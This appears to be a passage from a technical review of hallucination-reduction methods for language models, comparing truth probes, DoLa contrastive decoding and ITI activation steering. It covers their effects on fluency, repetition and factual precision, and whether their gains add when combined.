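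Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied whether the model's own answer is right, a question closer to hallucination. They trained a separate probe on each of seven datasets. Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all ask for general facts, worked on one another's questions, but those for biology and math did not transfer to other subjects. The cosine similarity between two probes' directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. The activations clustered mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right.

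More varied training data helps mainly if it includes the kind of question the probe will face. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on a seventh, performance dropped substantially. Adding the seventh to the training data almost closed the gap. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and fiction, but did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all of these, including sycophantic lies, did well on each. Ying and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets made probes transfer reliably to new ones, so enough variety may make up for a missing task.

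### From recognizing truth to recalling a fact

A direction that works as a probe in many domains may still work poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,024 SimpleQA questions that they had not used to find the directions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.

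The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, while directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer only about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The effect was largest on questions where the model already strongly favored the correct answer, and close to zero where it favored the wrong one. Steering therefore made the model more confident in facts it could already recall, but rarely corrected an error.

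This points to a difference between misconceptions and rare facts. A general shift away from popular claims could be enough for a model to answer a question about a broken mirror, because it only has to avoid the myth. Naming the mayor of a small town requires raising the probability of one particular name. Ying and colleagues found that the effective directions worked by lowering the probability of the wrong answer, while the probability of the correct one stayed the same. This would help little with the mayor question if another wrong name became the most likely answer.

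### Does learning less make a method transfer better?

These failures seem to favor label-free decoding, since a method that learns nothing from a dataset cannot pick up its wording or typical errors. Sun's TRACE-LD, which does need training, lost most of its apparent gain when its training data no longer overlapped the test questions.

A method that learns nothing from labelled data can still fail on a new task. Using no labels protects DoLa from learning misleading patterns in a dataset, but its assumption about later layers may not hold for a particular model or type of question. Researchers need labelled answers to detect such a failure, and they found DoLa's losses on FACTOR with Gemma-2-2B and the large Llama 2 model only because they had those answers to check.

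The closest thing to a direct comparison does not favor DoLa either. Zhang and colleagues tested DoLa and the released ITI version of Llama2-7B-Chat on writing biographies, a task very different from TruthfulQA. Both slightly lowered factual precision, ITI by 1.4 points and DoLa by 2.5. Nobody has yet tuned both methods on one dataset, kept those settings, and compared the methods on several other datasets with the same model and scoring.

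Testing a method takes many more labels than building it. Forty questions may be enough to find ITI's directions, but Sun calculated that even all of TruthfulQA is too small to detect a gain of a few points reliably. Testing whether DoLa or ITI helps with tax law would take several hundred labelled tax questions, so choosing a label-free method would avoid only a small part of the labelling.

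## Fluency, repetition and factual precision in long answers

Most of the scores so far come from multiple-choice tests or answers of a sentence or two. But people also ask language models for biographies and explanations that run to hundreds of tokens, and small effects add up over that length. If a method causes a serious mistake at one token in 1,000, it spoils about 1% of ten-token answers but 39% of 500-token answers.

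A mistake also stays in the text, where it affects everything the model writes next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which James has four toys for the four dogs in his shelter. With DoLa, the model began by giving him four more toys than he needed, built the rest of its calculation on that number and reached 29 instead of 33. (Greedy decoding made a different mistake and reached 21.)

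### Why DoLa repeats itself

DoLa's subtraction does not boost tokens on which the layers agree, and Chuang and colleagues thought the method might harm grammar. They did not see this happen, but they found that models using DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning.

They do not explain why, but the choice of layer suggests a reason. For reasoning tasks, DoLa subtracts one of the lower layers, whereas LLaMA-7B seems to settle its predictions for copied words around the middle layers. A copied word would then gain most of its probability after the subtracted layer, and the contrast rewards that gain. Suppose the model has just finished a sentence and can either start a new one or repeat an old one, with these invented probabilities:

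| Next token | Layer 4 | Final layer | DoLa score | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a new sentence | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Repeats an old sentence | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 | 2.26 |

Ordinary greedy decoding moves on to the new sentence, but DoLa repeats the old one. The last column adds the repetition penalty of 1.2 that Chuang and colleagues use. If a token has already appeared, the penalty divides its score by 1.2 (or multiplies it by 1.2 if the score is negative). Here the penalty is just large enough to prevent the repeat.

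Subtracting a smaller model instead reduces repetition, because small models are themselves prone to it. Li, Holtzman and colleagues found that a large model alone gave repetitive text an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −3.20 for human text. After the subtraction, human text scored higher, at 0.62 against 0.21. Subtracting an early layer may not reduce repetition in this way, because layer 0 holds only the latest token and so has no tendency to repeat earlier sentences.

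In an appendix, Chuang and colleagues report that the repetition penalty improved DoLa's results on StrategyQA and GSM8K but made ordinary decoding worse. It helped the original contrastive decoding slightly, but not enough to match ordinary decoding. The penalty therefore seems to repair a problem that the contrast creates. It can also do harm, because a biography has to repeat its subject's name and a calculation has to repeat its numbers. In Zheng and Li's programming test, the penalty recovered only about a third of the points that Qwen3-1.7B lost with DoLa.

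With the repetition penalty, DoLa's prose seems to remain fluent. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to 80 open-ended questions for grammar and cohesion, ignoring accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 10. DoLa raised the average from 6.4 to 7.0 for LLaMA-7B, from 7.1 to 8.0 for the 13B model and from 6.9 to 7.8 for the 33B model, and left the 65B model at 8.0. However, the models sampled these answers at a temperature of 0.7, so much of the improvement may come from the plausibility threshold alone.

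### The cost of steering every token

ITI adds the same vectors at every token, including commas and other tokens unrelated to truth. Li, Patel and colleagues measured the side effects on ordinary web text using cross-entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so a higher value means worse prediction. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far steering shifts the model's predictions from its normal ones.

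| Model | Cross-entropy without ITI | With ITI | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2.16 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 2.56 | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 2.63 | 3.36 | 1.41 |

For LLaMA-7B, an increase of 0.32 means that the actual next token typically gets about 27% less probability. Over 100 tokens, this makes the whole passage about 10¹⁴ times less likely.

The damage depends heavily on which activations ITI changes. In a separate test on LLaMA-7B, Li, Patel and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them, each at its best steering strength:

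| What ITI changes | Strength | Truthful | True\*Info | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with the most accurate probes | 20 | 45.1 | 42.3 | 2.41 |
| All heads | 5 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 2.19 |
| Single numbers with the largest probe weights | 15 | 55.3 | 39.2 | 4.01 |

The version in the last row steers as many numbers as the one in the first, but they are picked individually from all the heads rather than as whole heads. The model then typically gives the actual next token less than a sixth of its normal probability. This version gave the most truthful answers but also damaged the model most, so a researcher who looked only at truthfulness would have chosen it.

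These tests probably miss part of the problem in long answers, because the model was predicting text written by people. When it writes its own answer, it also has to continue from text it produced under steering, and the altered activations stay in the key-value cache. *VERS* (2026) cites earlier work in which editing the state at every token made a model incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

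Steering the prompt may be particularly disruptive. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that the maximum strength for a LLaMA model was 80 when steering only the generated tokens, 5 when steering the whole prompt, and 3 when steering both. For a Gemma model, the limits were 50, 5 and 3. Storing ITI in a model's biases steers the prompt as well, so a strength chosen for generated tokens alone could be too high.

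### Repetition and incoherence in newer models

Recent measurements mostly concern steering towards a personality or emotion, or away from toxic language, but they show how constant steering affects longer text. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. Steering every token raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, from 23.0 to 41.2. The share of repeated three-token sequences rose from 1% to 9%, despite a repetition penalty.

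Across a wider range of behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steering, compared with about 88 for putting the instruction in the prompt. Steered models more often repeated themselves or changed the subject abruptly. Steering reduces fluency much more in some models than in others. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), nearly all of GPT-2's output stopped being fluent once the steering strength reached 1.5, while a Gemma model stayed fluent in most of the same tests.

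The recent test closest to truthfulness is in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which steers Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty. When the steering was uniform, cross-entropy kept rising with its strength, and an automated judge rated the answers less coherent. Two versions with more targeted steering changed the activations in a more controlled way, but their cross-entropy also stayed well above that of the normal, well-behaved model.

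Standard benchmarks may not reveal this kind of damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that losses on tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict when Qwen2.5-7B's text would become incoherent. Anyone who steers a model that writes long answers therefore needs to check those answers directly.

### Precision in biographies

Fluent text can still be false. Zhang, Cui and colleagues used FActScore to measure the factual precision of generated biographies. Contrastive decoding here uses the 7B chat model as the amateur:

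| Model and decoding | Requests answered (%) | Facts per biography | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, greedy | 37.5 | 45.7 | 63.8 |
| 7B, ITI | 41.9 | 40.8 | 62.4 |
| 7B, DoLa | 40.7 | 48.7 | 61.3 |
| 7B, ICD | 36.1 | 46.6 | 66.3 |
| 13B, greedy | 77.0 | 37.6 | 52.5 |
| 13B, contrastive decoding | 74.2 | 39.8 | 53.5 |
| 70B, greedy | 50.5 | 42.8 | 64.4 |
| 70B, contrastive decoding | 62.2 | 48.7 | 60.3 |

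On the 7B model, only ICD improved precision. Ordinary contrastive decoding raised precision by one point on the 13B model and lowered it by four on the 70B model.

The losses may come from the models answering more requests rather than from the methods introducing errors. Precision covers only the people the model agreed to write about, and a model that answers more requests probably writes about more obscure people. DoLa raised the share of requests answered from 37.5% to 40.7%. If the original biographies stayed equally accurate and the extra ones averaged 32% precision, overall precision would fall to DoLa's 61.3%. An average of about 50% for the extra biographies would explain ITI's loss, and 43% would explain the 70B model's. All of these averages are plausible, since the 7B base model, which answered every request, scored only 23.6%.

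ICD's gain is harder to attribute to unanswered requests. It answered slightly fewer requests than greedy decoding, but the biographies it dropped would have had to contain no true facts to account for the whole improvement. However, ICD had the advantage of an amateur model trained on false biographies, which closely matched the test.

The number of facts in each biography also matters. Multiplying it by precision gives about 29 supported facts per biography for greedy decoding, 25 for ITI, 30 for DoLa and 31 for ICD. ITI loses little precision, but its biographies contain about four fewer supported facts than those from greedy decoding. DoLa's contain about one more supported fact and two more unsupported ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports an extreme case among methods that retrain the model. The method with the highest precision on biographies wrote one-sentence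 answers averaging 0.4 supported facts.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare ICD's biographies with those from greedy decoding on 80 topics. It rated ICD's version more factual on 32 topics and less factual on 17. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty. For fluency and for staying on topic, it rated about 50 of the 80 pairs as ties and divided the rest almost evenly. ICD seems to improve accuracy in this test without making the biographies less fluent or relevant.

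### Precision and length on LongFact

LongFact asks for much longer answers, often more than 1,000 tokens. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 120 of its prompts to test ActLCD, their method for deciding when to apply DoLa's contrast. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into facts and judged them. Besides precision, the benchmark reports recall, which is the number of supported facts divided by 128, and F1, which combines the two. Each cell gives greedy decoding, DoLa and ActLCD, in that order:

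| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7 / 85.2 / 86.6 | 92.4 / 83.7 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 84.4 / 91.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 84.2 / 83.5 / 86.4 | 95.8 / 98.3 / 90.0 | 89.6 / 90.3 / 88.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.9 / 85.2 / 85.8 | 78.1 / 75.4 / 77.6 | 81.3 / 80.0 / 81.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83.8 / 83.7 / 84.0 | 100.7 / 104.1 / 104.6 | 91.5 / 92.8 / 93.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 81.8 / 82.2 / 83.2 | 80.8 / 81.1 / 82.9 | 81.3 / 81.6 / 83.0 |

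DoLa lowered Llama-3.1-8B's F1 by four points without making its answers less accurate. With DoLa, the model wrote about 107 supported facts per answer instead of 118, and slightly fewer false ones. DoLa changed precision by less than a point on all five models, so most of its effect on F1 came from how much the models wrote. The loss on Llama would matter little to a user who wants a short, reliable answer.

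ActLCD raised precision on every model by 0.2 to 2.2 points, far less than its gains on TruthfulQA. SLED, which adjusts the final logits using all the earlier layers, lowered recall on all five models and changed precision by less than a point. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that SLED tends to end answers early.

There is less evidence on steering. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) applied ITI to LongFact with directions learned from TruthfulQA, also on 120 samples. The directions transferred well to Qwen2-7B-Instruct but poorly to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. RADIANT, the paper's own steering method, had the highest precision on both models.

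### Intervening at fewer tokens

If the damage grows with every steered token, the simplest remedy is to steer fewer of them. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that randomly chooses whether to steer each token. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Steering emotions took more tokens, with 70% giving over 75% of the full effect. On Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered. The best steering strength rose as that share fell, so steering fewer tokens may require steering each one more strongly.

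*Right Token, Right Time* chooses the tokens more carefully. Its main method measures how far the current activation already points in the desired direction and computes a probability of steering:

probability = base rate + a × current shortfall + b × average recent shortfall

The shortfall is the gap between a target level and the measured one, and a and b are fixed weights. The program limits the result to between 0 and 1. A passage that has drifted away from the target for several tokens therefore gets more steering than one with a single stray word. Results on Gemma 2 2B were:

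| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 1% |
| A random half | 30.2 | 4% |
| Half, chosen by shortfall | 23.9 | 1% |
| All | 41.2 | 9% |

Neither paper tested truthfulness, and the second method may be hard to adapt to it. ITI learns its directions from the last token of complete answers. An unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Washington State is" does not yet make a claim that could be true or false, so a low reading at that point may not mean that the model needs correcting.

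Another option is to steer only the beginning of the output. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering a short opening stretch of OLMo 3 7B's output kept most of the effect on harmful requests and preserved more of the model's general ability than steering throughout. In one example, steering only the last token of the prompt made the model write "Sorry" and then refuse without further steering. Early steering is less likely to correct a date 300 tokens into a biography, because a biography introduces new facts in every sentence, while a refusal follows naturally from its first word.

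*VERS* instead spreads its steering across the answer, editing a reasoning model's activations only at paragraph breaks, about 3 to 5% of tokens, to reduce expressions of doubt. On 120 maths questions with answers of up to 6,144 tokens, the effect did not fade and repetition fell as the answer went on. The edits strongly changed the token right after each break but hardly affected later tokens through the cache.

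The comparable remedy for contrastive decoding is to subtract only where the model is uncertain. In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare the model's confidence at each token with its confidence at recent ones. When confidence is unusually low, they subtract the prediction the same model makes from a copy of the text in which a meaningless placeholder replaces the words it wrote most confidently. With this method, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 73.8% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 67.9% to 71.7% on the 2025 one. Its answers to both became shorter. Tang and colleagues did not test factual writing.

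ActLCD's experiments give some reason to expect that DoLa would also benefit from contrasting only where the model is uncertain. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a simple rule on StrategyQA that contrasted only where the model was confident. It scored below greedy decoding on four of five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which improved slightly when DoLa contrasted at every token. The benefit therefore seems to come from contrasting at the uncertain tokens, at least for that model.

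## Combining layer contrast with activation steering

ITI acts before the model reaches its prediction and DoLa acts afterwards, so one program can easily run both. Li and colleagues call ITI "orthogonal to the choice of the decoding algorithm", and Zhang, Juan and colleagues argue that SLED is compatible with other methods because it only contrasts layers and does not change the rest of the model. Adding ITI would also require almost no extra computation.

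However, even if two methods can run together, their gains may not add. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and each method alone corrects 15 of those answers. Together they would correct 30 if they fix different answers, but only 15 if they fix the same ones. One method could also undo what the other does.

*Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) has an example of gains that fail to add up. It combines ITI with worked examples in the prompt on LLaMA-7B:

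| Method | Truthful | True\*Info |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.9 | 23.0 |
| ITI | 32.8 | 28.6 |
| Worked examples | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Both | 49.2 | 39.4 |

If the True\*Info gains had been additive, the last score would have been 45.1. ITI still made more of the answers truthful, but they must have become less informative by about as much. The paper's own steering method, which uses several directions and steers more strongly where a probe detects an untruthful activation, combined better with the examples. It scored 39.1 alone and 46.6 with the examples, though fully additive gains would have given 55.6.

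DoLa and ITI may complement each other because they have opposite effects on refusals. When Chen, Xiong and colleagues tested each method on the 7B Llama 2 chat model, ITI made refusals more common and DoLa made them rarer. DoLa could therefore offset some of ITI's evasiveness, but it could also remove part of ITI's steering.

### How subtraction can cancel steering

DoLa in effect applies the output head to the difference between the final running vector, h_N, and the premature layer's, h_M. Suppose steering adds a vector v at layer l. Suppose also that later layers pass v on unchanged and that the model does no rescaling. Every running vector from layer l onwards then contains v, and the difference depends on where the premature layer lies:

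Premature layer before l: (h_N + v) − h_M = (h_N − h_M) + v

Premature layer after l: (h_N + v) − (h_M + v) = h_N − h_M

In the first case the shift survives in full. In the second it disappears, because both predictions contain it.

Take the capital of Washington State again, with steering at layer 14 that adds 2 to Olympia's logit. Each pair below gives invented values for Seattle and Olympia, in that order:

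| | Layer 8 | Layer 20 | Final | Final minus layer 8 | Final minus layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Steering at layer 14 | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (4, 5) | (3, 4) | (2, 1) |

Without steering, the answer is Seattle with or without DoLa. With steering, the answer is Olympia under ordinary greedy decoding, and also under DoLa when it subtracts layer 8. When DoLa subtracts layer 20, the scores are exactly the same as without steering, and the answer is Seattle again. In that case, steering can affect the output only through the plausibility threshold, which uses the steered final probabilities to decide which tokens are candidates.

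In the published TruthfulQA settings for LLaMA-7B, DoLa chooses its contrast layer from layers 16 to 31 and usually picks layer 16. ITI's most accurate probe is in layer 14, before that layer, so DoLa may subtract part of ITI's shift. Choosing from the lower bucket of layers, which DoLa uses for FACTOR and reasoning, should preserve more of the shift.

A version of contrastive decoding that keeps the final layer's scores is safer. O'Brien and Lewis's formula, with contrast strength β, multiplies the steering shift by 1 + β if the premature layer comes before the steering, and leaves the shift unchanged if it comes after. In the toy case with layer 20, Olympia stays ahead as long as β is below 1.

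### Why the cancellation is unlikely to be exact

ITI steers 48 heads in more than one layer. Subtracting layer 16 can remove only what ITI added up to that layer, so any shift from higher layers remains.

Later layers also transform the shift that ITI adds. If the layers after layer 20 tripled the shift in the toy case, Olympia would gain 2 at layer 20 and 6 at the final layer, so the subtraction would leave a gain of 4. The shift may also have no effect on the output head's prediction at layer 20, for example because only a later layer turns a general signal about truth into support for Olympia, and the subtraction would then cancel none of it. Subtracting a nearly uniform early-layer distribution, as DoLa does in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would also leave the steering in place.

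Rescaling could instead make DoLa remove too much of the shift. Suppose the running vector has length 10 at layer 20 and 40 at the end, and the shift has length 2 at both. After the model rescales both vectors to length 1, the shift has length 0.2 at layer 20 and 0.05 at the end. Subtracting the layer-20 vector from the final one leaves a shift of −0.15, which points away from the truthful direction.

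Steering can change which layer DoLa subtracts. In the toy case, layers 8 and 20 are equally far from the final prediction without steering. Once both layer 20 and the final layer contain the shift, the divergence between them falls from about 0.029 to 0.018, while layer 8's divergence from the final layer stays at 0.029. DoLa would then choose layer 8, and the shift would remain after the subtraction. This works only if the bucket includes layers below the steered one, which the TruthfulQA bucket on LLaMA-7B mostly does not.

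Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, report an example that fits the cancellation argument. They tested DoLa on FLAN-T5, a family of Google models in which a separate encoder reads the prompt. One prompt asked for a blog post ending with "Naomi thanks you for reading." Without DoLa, the largest model wrote only that sentence. With DoLa, it wrote something more like a blog post but left out the ending. Sun and colleagues suggest that both contrasted layers already contained the instruction, so the contrast favored the natural-sounding text that only the later layers had added. They base this explanation on a single example, and the experiment did not involve steering.

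In a separate experiment, they steered the same model family to follow instructions instead of completing familiar proverbs. In the three models tested, steering worked best at layer 2 of 8, layer 5 of 12 and layer 10 of 24, and much less well near the first or last layer. If truthful directions behave similarly, the best layer to steer will usually be below DoLa's upper bucket.

### What happened when researchers combined methods

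Tests of DoLa with ITI are hard to find. Chuang and colleagues list the two as separate rows, and Sun also tests them only one at a time. The closest measured combination is ITI with SLED, which Zhang, Juan and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also combined SLED with ICD, which subtracts a model trained to hallucinate. The rows marked "if additive" add each method's separate gain to the greedy score:

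| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 35.6 | 57.5 | 32.1 |
| SLED | 37.1 | 63.9 | 32.9 |
| ITI | 36.6 | 65.6 | 34.9 |
| ITI + SLED, if additive | 38.1 | 72.0 | 35.7 |
| ITI + SLED, measured | 43.3 | 65.8 | 37.7 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |
| ICD + SLED, if additive | 47.8 | 75.5 | 42.1 |
| ICD + SLED, measured | 46.9 | 72.1 | 43.6 |

Combining ITI and SLED improved MC1 by far more than the sum of their separate gains, and MC3 by somewhat more than the sum. On MC2, the combination scored almost the same as ITI alone. The MC1 result is encouraging because the combination answered about 55 more questions correctly than ITI alone. But this result comes from one model and a multiple-choice test, and ITI's own scores are hard to reconcile with other results. ITI raised MC2 by 8 points here, whereas Zhang, Cui and colleagues found almost no change with the released ITI version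 of the same chat model.

SLED is also a weak test of the cancellation argument. It keeps the final layer's logits, and therefore most of ITI's effect, whereas DoLa keeps only the difference between layers.

For ICD, the combination beats both single methods on every measure, but on MC1 and MC2 the gain is smaller than the sum of the two methods' separate gains. The ICD scores match those its developers had already published, so Zhang, Juan and colleagues may have copied them from a test with a different baseline.

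SLED reportedly improves the methods it is combined with by 1% to 12%. Those gains are relative to the other method alone, and the combination often doesn't beat SLED alone. For example, adding SLED to ordinary contrastive decoding raised the 13B chat model's MC1 from 28.2 to 36.5, but SLED alone scored 37.1.

The same experiments include one combination with DoLa, and it went badly. The other method was Activation Decoding, which reads activations to adjust token scores but does not change them. These are the MC2 scores:

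| Llama 2 model | Greedy | Activation Decoding | DoLa | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 59.4 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 39.1 |
| 7B chat | 57.5 | 58.1 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| 13B base | 62.8 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 37.7 |
| 13B chat | 63.1 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 50.4 |

DoLa and Activation Decoding each performed close to greedy decoding or better on their own, but combining them lowered results by 7 to 25 points. When SLED replaced DoLa, the results stayed within about a point of those for SLED alone. Activation Decoding adds nothing to the activations, so the loss can't come from cancelled steering. Evidently, two methods that both change the next-token scores can interfere in other ways.

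*Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* reports combining TruthX with fine-tuning. Published work that combines TruthX with contrastive decoding is hard to find, as is work that combines DoLa with ITI.

### Steering a model to hallucinate, then subtracting it

Another hybrid uses steering to create the amateur model. Zhang, Yu and Feng showed that reversing TruthX's truthful direction makes a model hallucinate. A program could run the model once normally and once with the direction reversed, then subtract the second prediction from the first. This needs no second set of weights, and the amateur keeps much of the expert's fluency.

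It may also amount to ordinary steering. Let z be a token's normal logit, and suppose reversed steering lowers it by s. With contrast strength β, the score is:

(1 + β)z − β(z − s) = z + βs

If steering in the truthful direction would raise the logit by the same s, the subtraction has the same effect as truthful steering at β times the strength, but it requires a second run of the model. The equivalence is only approximate because a model's response to steering is not linear. The hybrid could be better where strong steering damages the text, since it leaves the normal run unsteered. But reversed TruthX tends to produce pure fantasy, and subtracting that may do little to correct a plausible error like Seattle.

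*ASCD* (2025) steers both predictions, in models that answer questions about pictures. One run pays more attention to the image and the other less. If a picture shows something in an unexpected color, the first run is more likely to name the color actually shown. The method then combines the two sets of logits:

final = (1 + α) × positively steered − α × negatively steered

If the two runs shift a token's logit by s and −s, the combined logit is z + (1 + 2α)s. At α = 1, the method roughly triples the effect of the positive steering. A fair comparison would therefore include positive steering alone at both normal and about triple strength.

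For text, the closest tested hybrid is HICD, which disrupts chosen attention heads and subtracts the resulting prediction. Jiang and colleagues found mixed gains on stored facts and larger ones on NQ-Swap, where each question comes with a passage altered to give a different name as the answer. HICD raised LLaMA-7B's exact matches from 56.3% to 69.6%, while DoLa left them at 56.1%. However, to score on this test, the model must follow the altered passage even when it has stored the real answer. A simpler method, which subtracts the model's prediction without the passage, reached 68.2%. HICD does not combine two separate gains, because its disrupted run is useful only as an amateur.

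Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang's CoDec combines the two families by using a classifier on the activations to choose between tokens. It adds no steering vector, so there is no shift that subtraction could cancel.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure the cancellation without labels. They would run a model over the same text with and without steering, and record how much steering changes the gap between two candidate tokens, both in the final logits and in DoLa's scores. Dividing the change in DoLa's scores by the change in the logits gives about 1 if DoLa preserves the shift, about 0 if it cancels the shift, and a negative number if it reverses the shift.

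To find the cause, they would steer one layer at a time and fix the premature layer. In a 32-layer model, the simple derivation makes these predictions:

| Steered layer | Subtract layer 8 | Subtract layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Shift survives | Shift cancels |
| 24 | Shift survives | Shift survives |

The second row is needed because layer 20 might simply be a worse amateur than layer 8. Sun's results suggest the difference would be small on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without steering, seven DoLa settings, including fixed layers 8, 16 and 24, all scored between 58% and 60% on that model.

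A second stage would compare written answers produced with greedy decoding, ITI, DoLa, and the two methods combined. The gains are additive if the combination improves on greedy decoding by the sum of the two separate gains. Testing this takes more questions than comparing two methods, because it compares two differences. If those differences vary independently and by similar amounts, the smallest effect reliably detectable with TruthfulQA rises from Sun's 4.8 points to about 6.8. Detecting a two-point departure from additivity would take roughly 9,400 questions, which would require a much larger set, such as TriviaQA.

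The experiment should also include ITI alone at several strengths, since the combination may do no more than a stronger vector would. Another useful control would replace the subtraction with random noise, as Bendre and colleagues did in image models. They averaged three runs so that the result did not depend on a single draw. The researchers should also report refusals separately. If DoLa removes most of the steering but also stops the model from replying "I have no comment", True\*Info could rise even though the two methods' effects on factual accuracy largely cancel.
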